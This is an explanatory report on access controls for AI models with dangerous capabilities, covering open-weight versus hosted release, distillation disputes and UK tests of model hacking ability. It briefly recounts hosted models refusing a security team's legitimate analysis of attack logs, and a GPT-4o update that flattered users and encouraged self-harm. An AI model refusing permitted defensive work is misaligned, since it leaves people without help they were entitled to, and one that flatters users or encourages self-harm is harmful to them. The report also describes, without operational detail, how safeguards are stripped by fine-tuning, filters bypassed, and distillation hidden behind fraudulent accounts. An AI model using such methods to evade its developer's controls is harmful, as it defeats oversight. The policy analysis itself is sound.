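# International access controls and responsible release practices for AI models with dangerous capabilities

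## What it means to control access to an AI model

Developers and governments use access controls to decide who may use an AI model, for what purposes and in what form. These controls target a small set of dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that would materially help someone cause large-scale harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or making a biological weapon. They aim to slow proliferation, the spread of such a capability to people or states that did not have it, without denying the model to everyone with a legitimate use for it. A restriction slows proliferation only while the people it shuts out cannot get the capability from another model or a copy of the same one.

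The most important decision about access to an AI model is whether outsiders get a copy of its weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes a language model as an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The weights hold most of what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run, study and alter the model, with or without the developer's consent.

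### One model, released twice

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the same model both ways within eleven days. On 16 July 2026 it launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, through its own apps and through an API, a channel by which other companies' software can send requests to a model. This is hosted access: the weights stay on a server, and users send text and get text back. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, promised the weights themselves by 27 July. On that day, as Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported, the company posted them on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under a licence that lets people download, modify and run them. K3 became an open-weight model. The whole of it is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, which fits on an ordinary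 hard drive. (Open-weight is narrower than open source, which would normally include the training code and information about the data.)

The two releases left Moonshot with very different powers over what happened next.

| Action | While K3 ran only on Moonshot's servers | Once others held the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Inspect requests and answers for signs of abuse | No view of private copies |
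| Fix a safeguard | Change it once, for every user | Publish a new version that nobody has to install |
| Ban a user | Close the account | Close the account, while the user runs a copy elsewhere |
| Withdraw the model | Stop serving it | Ask websites to delete it, while existing copies go on working |

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that a host can also limit request rates and investigate abuse, and that a developer loses all of these controls over any copy that someone downloads. Moonshot can still police its own service, and any other company that hosts K3 can police its own servers, but a user banned by one host can move to another.

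In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, for which no such reversal was possible.

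After an open release, a developer can still learn something about how the model is used. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists some indirect methods: embedding a fingerprint in the weights so that modified versions are traceable, monitoring the versions that people post publicly, and inferring likely misuse from abuse of similar hosted models. These methods can reveal a type of misuse, but they do not identify the person running a private copy or allow the developer to stop that person.

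### Why safeguards come off a downloaded model

Many safeguards, or measures against misuse, are separate from the model itself. Filters, for example, are programs that read each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. Everything passes through them when the model runs on a developer's server, but a user who runs the model on a private machine can leave them out. This is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls such safeguards trivial to disable.

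Training a model to refuse certain requests changes some of its weights. Anyone who has the weights can reverse that change by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant training can at most make removing them laborious.

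A model can resist manipulative prompts without being resistant to tampering. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but added that users who run such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are.

Hosted models are not secure either, because users regularly find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things it was trained to refuse. But the host may notice the attempt, and can then fix the weakness and close the account.

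Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is one protection that may still work after a model is downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence that this prevents malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues point to studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, but also to one in which it did not work on gpt-oss. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, since attackers and defenders of software need much the same knowledge.

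K3 is an imperfect example of what a developer loses by releasing a model's weights, because it had few working cyber safeguards to begin with. Four days before the weights came out, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published a test of the hosted version. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. In one run out of ten, it completed the entire 32-step attack, on a network without active defenders. By releasing the weights on 27 July, Moonshot mainly lost the option of later adding safeguards that would apply to every user.

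### From fully closed to fully open

Hosted access and open weights are two points on a longer scale. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, based on releases from 2018 to 2022. At the first, fully closed level, nobody outside the developer can use the system, and the public may not know it exists. The second is staged release, in which a developer releases a model in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. The third is access through a website or app. The fourth is access through an API, which allows more research but still lets the developer track accounts and limit requests. Both the third and fourth levels are hosted access in the broad sense, since the weights never leave the server. The fifth level is downloadable weights, and at the sixth the developer publishes everything, including training data and code. Each step towards openness makes outside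 research and auditing easier and control harder.

Staged release does not fit this scale well, because it is a timetable and the other levels are forms of access. K3 reached three of those other levels (app, API and downloadable weights) in less than two weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* omits staged release from its seven-level version of the scale and adds a level at which customers may fine-tune a model without receiving its weights.

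*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) provides the theory behind the hosted part of the scale. Until then, debate had mostly been about which research to publish and which to keep secret. Shevlane argued that a model is both information, in the form of a file people can copy, and a tool people can use, and that a developer can share the tool without sharing the file. Shevlane compared this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

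Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. They are largely ineffective unless modification and reproduction controls also stop users from getting around them by altering the model or building their own version, for instance by distillation (training a new model on the outputs of the original).

Shevlane argues that developers cannot limit a model to good uses by publishing the file and holding back some crucial part, because no amount of practical knowledge enables only the good uses. Researchers at Microsoft tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not use the model at all or found replacement code online and could use it without restriction.

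One objection to structured access is that it lets a few companies decide who gets a powerful technology, and Solaiman treats this concentration of power as one of the main arguments for openness. Shevlane replies that an open release gives each user the freedom to use a model but no say in how others use it, and that wider availability often helps those who are already powerful. For example, anyone can buy handcuffs, but the police still make the arrests. This is a fair answer to the claim that openness is democratic in itself, but it does not make a company's own decisions about access legitimate. Shevlane accepts this and proposes that governments or independent bodies set the standards.

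Open weights also have benefits that hosting cannot fully reproduce. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mentions that an organisation can run such a model without sending any data to its maker, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Any restriction on releasing weights takes these benefits away from people who were never a threat.

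### Whom a restriction affects

"Keeping a model from the wrong people" can refer to several different effects. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models release decisions mathematically in terms of the groups involved, and its distinctions are useful even without the mathematics.

Well-resourced adversaries are state agencies, organised criminals and others with money and skill. If they cannot use a model openly, they can try to steal its weights, distil it by training another model on its outputs, buy access through intermediaries, or use a comparable foreign release. A restriction delays them for as long as the fastest of these routes takes, and safeguards that can be removed hardly slow them.

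Opportunistic misusers lack the means and patience to get around access restrictions, so restrictions hold them back far more than they do determined misusers. Even safeguards that an expert could remove deter people who do not know how. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removing a model from the main hosting sites as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones.

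Selected defenders are organisations that a developer allows to use a model before the general public can, for example through a trusted-access programme that checks users' identity and purpose. They benefit from the restriction provided they put their protections in place before adversaries find a substitute for the model.

All other defenders, including many independent software maintainers and organisations with small security budgets, get access only when the public does. They usually lack the adversary's alternative routes, so a restriction can delay them for longer than the people it is aimed at. Commey shows that restriction gives well-resourced adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than these defenders do.

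This does not mean that the developer should publish the weights, because publication is irreversible and also equips opportunistic misusers. In Commey's calculations, each of four policies is best under some assumptions: controlled access, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The inputs are illustrative, so a developer cannot use the calculations to pick a policy, but they do show what the developer would have to find out before choosing one.

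### Why weights are not like uranium

People who want to stop dangerous AI from spreading often cite nuclear controls as a precedent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states can keep AI capabilities from rogue actors by securing AI chips, research and weights, much as they keep fissile material from terrorists.

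Nuclear controls depend on scarce materials. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and whoever controls the supply can decide who gets any. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but they are smuggled. A trained model is software that costs almost nothing to copy, so there is no physical stock to inspect or return. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium in some detail, but acknowledges that releasing model weights has no obvious counterpart in nuclear proliferation.

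Hardware requirements still make some models harder to run. Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, and few individuals own that many. But people can rent computing power from cloud companies, and smaller models need much less of it. For example, gpt-oss-120b runs on a single high-end chip.

The nuclear comparison is therefore most useful before release, when the weights exist in a few guarded places and theft is the main worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, but it also warns that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Once the weights are published, the comparison offers little guidance on recovering the model. Hatz would still find it useful at that point, because one use of the analogy is to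 show which nuclear policies will not transfer to AI.

### The capabilities at issue

The capabilities that prompt restrictions are mainly cyber, biological and chemical. Biology has been a concern in open releases for some time. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

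Most access-control practice in 2026, however, concerns cyber capabilities. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Controlling access is unusually hard in cyber because a model that finds a software flaw helps both those who want to exploit it and those who want to repair it. Developers therefore cannot just remove the ability and have to choose who gets to use it. Lessons from cyber may only partly apply to biology, where defenders cannot respond to a new threat with a software update.

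Anyone considering a restriction must first ask whether another company or country will supply a substitute, and how soon. If the delay is worthwhile, the developer must choose a form of release, then decide whom to give access and when to revoke it. Governments must decide whether to leave these choices to developers or restrict a model through export law. They must also decide which allies should share in testing and access, and what can be done about developers and states outside the arrangement. Finally, they must decide what an agreement between states would have to contain.

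## Why one country or one company can undo the restraint of others

A developer that withholds a model controls only that model. Even when nearly every other developer and government is careful, an adversary can still get similar capabilities elsewhere, because it needs only one source and any one of many developers may misjudge a release or profit from it.

### The earliest source sets the delay

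An adversary can try several routes to a capability at once, such as theft, distillation and waiting for a foreign release, and only one of them has to work. Commey puts this into numbers by giving each route a rate, which is roughly the chance that the route succeeds in the next month if it has not succeeded already. If the rate stays constant, the average wait is one divided by the rate, so a route with a rate of one-twelfth per month takes 12 months on average. For independent routes the rates add up, and the average wait for whichever succeeds first is

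1 ÷ (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + 1/m₃ + …)

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the mean times of the separate routes.

Suppose an adversary has three routes, with mean times of 36, 24 and 12 months. The rates add up to 11/72 per month, which gives an average wait of about 6.5 months. If a government or company closes one route, the added wait depends heavily on which one it closes.

| Route closed | Rates that remain | Average wait |
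|---|---|---|
| None | 1/36 + 1/24 + 1/12 | 6.5 months |
| The 36-month route | 1/24 + 1/12 | 8 months |
| The 24-month route | 1/36 + 1/12 | 9 months |
| The 12-month route | 1/36 + 1/24 | 14.4 months |

Closing the fastest route more than doubles the average wait, while closing the slowest adds about six weeks. A company that restricts its own model can close only the routes that depend on that model, and it may not know whether those are the fast ones. If a developer in another country starts publishing comparable models and this adds a fourth route with a mean wait of 12 months, the average wait falls from 6.5 months to 4.2.

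This is weakest-link reasoning, in which the least protected source has the most influence on when a capability gets out. But the slower routes also shorten the average wait. If every route took a fixed time, the adversary would wait 12 months for the fastest. Because the times are uncertain, one of the two slower routes succeeds first in 5 cases out of 11, which lowers the average to 6.5 months.

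The formula assumes that each route has a constant rate and that the routes are independent. A constant rate poorly describes training a model, which hardly ever succeeds in the first month and becomes more likely to succeed as the work advances. Independence rules out what Commey calls common shocks, events that speed up or slow down several routes together. If the three routes in the example always ran early or late together, the average wait would be 12 months instead of 6.5. Real routes share some inputs, above all computing power, so adding their rates will often make the wait look shorter than it is.

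Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic had made theirs harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work and that the latest Google and Meta releases were attractive substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore delayed Moonshot, but the length of the delay depended on Google and Meta, whose safeguards they did not control.

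### Many developers, each deciding alone

Developers who care only about the common good will still release too much if each acts on its own judgement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named and modelled this problem. In the model, several agents can each take an action that affects everyone, and each takes it only if it believes the overall result will be good. Some agents overestimate how good the result will be, and others underestimate it. When the action is in fact harmful, one sufficiently optimistic agent is enough to make it happen, however cautious the others are.

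Let p be the chance that a single developer judges a harmful release acceptable. The developer holds back with probability 1 − p, and n developers who judge independently all hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one releases is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 40%. With twenty developers, it is 64%. Developers also face the decision again with every generation of models, and if ten developers face it three times, the chance of at least one release reaches 79%.

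Bostrom and colleagues derive p, the chance that a single agent wrongly goes ahead, from the size of people's errors. In one of their cases, the action is clearly bad, with a true value of −1, and each agent sees that value plus a random error that is typically about 1 in size. A single agent then wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time, and a group of four does so about half the time, even though none of the four is selfish or leans towards action. This happens because the highest estimate decides, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. Auctions have the same problem, since the winning bidder is often the one who most overvalued the item. An older example is the introduction of the European rabbit to Australia. Many people could have introduced it, and one landowner did so in 1859 because he thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

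The model assumes that the errors are independent. AI developers read many of the same evaluations and hire from the same pool of people, so they will sometimes be wrong together. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance of a release would stay at 5%. Differences between developers raise that chance. If nine developers each have a 1% chance of releasing the model and one has a 41% chance, the average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one releases it is 46%, higher than when all ten are equally careful. A government assessing its risk should therefore pay more attention to the least cautious capable developer than to the industry average.

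Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, each with drawbacks. Developers could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, but this takes time and requires them to know who else could release a model. It may not settle the disagreement, and if the evidence is itself dangerous, sharing it can cause the harm they were trying to prevent.

A developer could also correct for the curse without communicating with the others. It would estimate the release's value on the assumption that it is the most optimistic of all the developers able to release, because its decision only matters in that case. In a worked example, an agent acting alone should go ahead on any positive estimate, each of two agents should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four should require at least 1, where 1 is the size of a typical error. The developer would need a rough count of the other developers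 and a way to express the value of a release as a number, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage the calculation.

The remaining approach is for developers to let others decide while keeping their own opinion. They could follow existing law, hold a majority vote, or release a model only if they believe a majority would agree. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference the following February produced guidelines. However, the institution developers defer to may be biased, or the electorate may be badly chosen. A vote among those able to release a model leaves out the people it might harm and any company that decided years ago not to build one. It may also include a participant who wants to influence the others but plans to release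 the model whatever the result.

National law can stop the companies inside one country from acting alone, but each country decides for itself what to allow. The one with the most favourable view of a release is the most likely to permit it, so the unilateralist's curse reappears between states. Requiring every state to agree would not remove the problem. Bostrom and colleagues show that it also applies to vetoes, since the more parties can block an agreement, the more likely it is that one of them wrongly does.

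### Who gains from a release and who bears the harm

So far the developers have had good intentions, but they also have commercial interests, which Commey models as profit minus the share of the harm the company itself bears. A release might earn its developer $10 million and cause $100 million of harm, mostly to others. If the developer bears 2% of that harm, through lawsuits or lost reputation, it still comes out $8 million ahead.

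Open release can bring in money because it gets a model adopted widely, encourages other companies to build tools around it, and may make it the technical standard. It also hurts competitors who charge for something similar. Commey notes that Meta argued for its open-weight Llama models partly on commercial grounds, telling businesses that they could run the largest Llama 3.1 model at about half the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Commey also notes that Meta acknowledged benefiting from a large community of users. Developers of hosted models have a milder form of the same incentive. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

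A closed model also has commercial advantages, because the developer keeps the subscription revenue and the data that customers generate. The developer may restrict access more than the public interest requires and describe the restriction as a safety measure. Its claims about the dangers of a rival's open release need the same scrutiny as the rival's claims about the benefits.

Competition further weakens each company's reasons for restraint. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a preliminary working paper on coordination failures, draws on the standard game theory result that when the gain from abandoning restraint is private and the harm falls on everyone, the temptation to abandon it grows with the number of participants. Suppose each release gains its developer 10 and causes harm of 40, which all the developers share equally. With two developers, each bears 20 of the harm from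 its own release, so it has no reason to go ahead. With ten, each bears only 4, so releasing leaves it 6 better off whatever the others do. But if all ten release, each gains 10 and bears 40, which leaves it 30 worse off than if all had held back.

The example assumes that each release does as much harm as the one before. But a second open model with the same dangerous capability may add little, since anyone who wanted the capability can already download the first. This makes it harder still for the remaining developers to hold back. It also lets every developer justify going first by arguing that someone else will soon release a comparable model anyway. The argument is sound if the forecast is right, but several developers acting on the same forecast can make it come true. Bostrom and colleagues recount how the physicist Joseph Rotblat at first kept quiet about the possibility of a nuclear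 chain reaction, then told colleagues once war broke out because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. This set off the British atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

Competition does not always undo restraint. Dasdan cites political scientist Robert Jervis's work on arms races, in which a state may prefer restraint as long as it expects restraint from others. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can also sustain an arrangement if they detect and punish breaches. An open release is easy to detect because it is public. Punishing it may deter the next release, but cannot recall the weights already released.

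Governments have similar reasons to be permissive. Gardels reports in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice called AI safety a global public good. Each country benefits from the precautions others take and would prefer to leave the burden to them. A country that hosts a widely used model also gains customers and influence abroad. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Commey summarises, supports open-weight models and the export of American AI systems to allies. China also promotes open models abroad. Commey observes that American support for open models may help defenders at home but also speed up the arrival of substitutes elsewhere.

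Companies can also take their business to countries with lighter rules. When US export controls limited the sale of advanced chips to China, Chinese AI companies responded by renting them in data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes a US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires licences for large amounts of this rented computing. According to Constantin, Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent capacity in Europe. A company facing strict release rules could in principle do something similar at lower cost by having a foreign subsidiary or partner publish the model. This is an inference from the chip case, however, and a developer with most of its staff and customers in the stricter country would be taking a larger risk than a company that rents servers.

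### How a capability gets out

When a developer publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1 and Moonshot did with K3, everyone gains access to the model at once, including people who could never have stolen or distilled one. Other ways of gaining access start from a model whose developer meant to keep control of it.

Weights can leak from a limited release. In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA for download to researchers it approved case by case. The following month, someone posted a link to the model on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks, the news site CyberScoop reported. A Meta spokesperson defended sharing models with researchers who could help evaluate them. In June, two senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks of the release and how it was changing its practices now that the model was available without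 restraint (Hawley, 2023).

The formula for the unilateralist's curse also applies to leaks of model weights. If a developer gives weights to 500 people, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing them on, the chance that at least one will is 39%. Careful vetting lowers the chance for each person, but every additional recipient raises the overall chance of a leak. Giving the same 500 people hosted access instead avoids this risk.

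Theft can involve trade secrets rather than model weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the US Justice Department's 2024 indictment of a former Google software engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Such secrets do not provide a finished model, but they shorten the time a competitor needs to build one. In the formula, this raises the rate of a route that was already open.

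Published methods have a similar effect, and they are harder to restrict because the reader needs only to understand them. Outsiders can also reconstruct a secret from public material. Bostrom and colleagues describe how staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew it. The magazine published it because its staff thought nuclear secrecy kept important policy from public scrutiny. In AI, companies and universities routinely publish training techniques, and any screening would have to separate the few dangerous papers from many useful ones. Some scientific journals agreed to try such screening in biology after two studies that critics thought could help people make bioweapons.

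Distillation has caused the most open dispute between governments. Companies commonly use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In September, according to Constantin, Anthropic linked another 23 million exchanges to Moonshot.

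That month the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, issued an advisory with the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency. In it, the agencies named six Chinese companies and, MeriTalk reported, said they had drawn on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024. The agencies consider the practice a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, according to CyberScoop. China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations as groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a ministry spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

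The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. In a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Reuters concluded that distillation can transfer selected skills to a smaller model but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

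Anthropic and the US government both have an interest in presenting distillation as decisive, since this would mean that export controls work better than Chinese progress suggests. There is some evidence for the more moderate claim that distillation makes a real contribution. One person familiar with Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next flagship, GLM-5.5. None of this shows how much of a dangerous capability passes from one model to the other. Anthropic reports that the companies wanted skills such as coding and using software tools, which are useful for both ordinary work and hacking. It also warns that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

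Resellers make large-scale distillation possible, and they also give buyers direct access to restricted models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it describes proxy services that buy access through networks of fraudulent accounts and resell it. One network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests to avoid detection. A buyer gets the original model with its safeguards and loses access when the developer finds and closes the account, but that may be enough for someone who needs the capability only briefly.

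### When a substitute is not enough

People who can obtain a model cannot always use it. Commey separates the moment when someone gets a model from the moment when it becomes useful to them, which can come much later. A single route usually takes as long as its slowest requirement. If a group can download the weights today but needs nine months to arrange the computing power, that route takes nine months. When one step can start only after another has finished, their times add up.

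Controls on a scarce input such as chips can therefore slow several routes to a substitute at once, which controls on one model cannot, because developers need the same chips to train a model independently, distill one on a large scale or run the largest downloadable models. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to people quoted by the Business Times. One of them said that the new licensing rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. These are early forecasts from anonymous sources, but they suggest that a single government can still delay substitutes when it controls an input that most of the routes need.

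The advantage may shrink as companies adapt. Constantin reports that Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips. In November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and which the company says performs as well as models with two to three trillion.

Skill also limits what attackers can do. An attacker with a capable model still has to choose a target, get into its systems and avoid being caught, and a model that is good at finding software flaws may be poor at these other steps. Whether another model can replace a restricted one therefore depends on the task. A restriction can still help prevent a complete, autonomous attack on a company's network even when unrestricted models can find individual flaws just as well.

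### When the lone releaser is right

A developer that releases a model against the judgement of all the others may have made the best decision. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle of conformity would not clearly have improved history, since people who defied their contemporaries were responsible for much of what now counts as progress. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures to conform may have been so strong that the unilateralist's curse happened to offset them.

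A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage people from acting alone, so a general rule of deferring to others would slow progress. It says opponents of an action should instead explain what specific harm it would cause. The post makes an exception for fields such as weapons technology, where it considers the dangers well understood and thinks well-meaning individuals are at most a minor part of the problem.

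That exception covers much of what access controls are for, but it shifts the emphasis from honest mistakes to incentives. In AI, the developer most likely to release a dangerous model may be the one with the most to gain commercially. The formula still applies, because it depends on how often someone releases a model, whatever the motive. The remedies change, however, because sharing evidence will do little to restrain a company that already understands the risk and expects others to bear it.

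An open release that some governments distrust can also help defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Commey, the company's security team first tried to analyse the attack with hosted commercial models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The team then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, running it on its own machines, which also kept sensitive material from outside companies. If every developer had withheld such models, Hugging Face would have needed a hosted provider willing to lift its safeguards during the emergency. Commey does not treat the episode as proof that open release is better overall, because one incident cannot show how often safeguards block defenders or how often the same weights help an attacker.

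## Estimating how much time a restriction buys

Before restricting a model, a developer needs to know how long the people it wants to keep out would take to get the capability elsewhere, and how much protection defenders could put in place in the meantime. Nobody has measured either directly. The closest public measure is release-date lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well.

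### The UK study of open-weight models

In July 2026, AISI compared the hacking abilities of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with those of older closed models and estimated a lag of four to seven months. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

Part of the study used 70 tasks, each testing one narrow skill such as attacking a website, breaking encryption or working out what a program does from its compiled code. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could do 18 of them, while 25 required one to three years of security experience, 19 required three to ten years, and 8 required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well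 as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network on which it later tested Kimi K3. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. The upper figure of seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models, and V4-Pro was further behind on this test.

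The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, but this helps only if the extra runs sometimes get past the step where the model usually stalls. AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so its actual costs may have differed. Commey adds that the prices cover only model use, not the attacker's labour or the work of getting access to a target.

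AISI acknowledges several limits to the study. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has only a few such networks, and it cannot tell whether a model stalled because a step was too hard or because the model lost track of a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The results cover only hacking and cannot be extrapolated to biology. As Commey points out, AISI has not published the 2025 results model by model, so outsiders cannot check how much the lag has narrowed.

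AISI also warned that the study could not predict whether open models would match the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The lag is measured on existing models, so a developer using it to decide whether to restrict a new one has to assume that the next open models will catch up at a similar pace.

### Newer measurements

Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 but did not convert the results into a lag in months. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which attackers run their own code on the target, while the strongest US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

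Whether K3 could replace those models therefore depended on what an attacker wanted to do. The security company Irregular reported the same pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open models, but on the company's hardest set of challenges it made progress without any verified successes.

By December, an open model had matched a closed model released after the April jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's newer model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the hosted version came about four months after Mythos 5 and the weights about five. AISI concluded that the lag had stayed roughly the same since July.

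*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither broke into the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models already had. With so few attempts, a difference of one success cannot show which model is better. Each successful K3.1 Pro attack cost about $42. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

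The lag also depends on what developers choose to publish. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said in October that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber capabilities. The model still refused none of AISI's tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it. If the reduction had any effect, the lag would have been shorter without it, and another developer may not make such a reduction.

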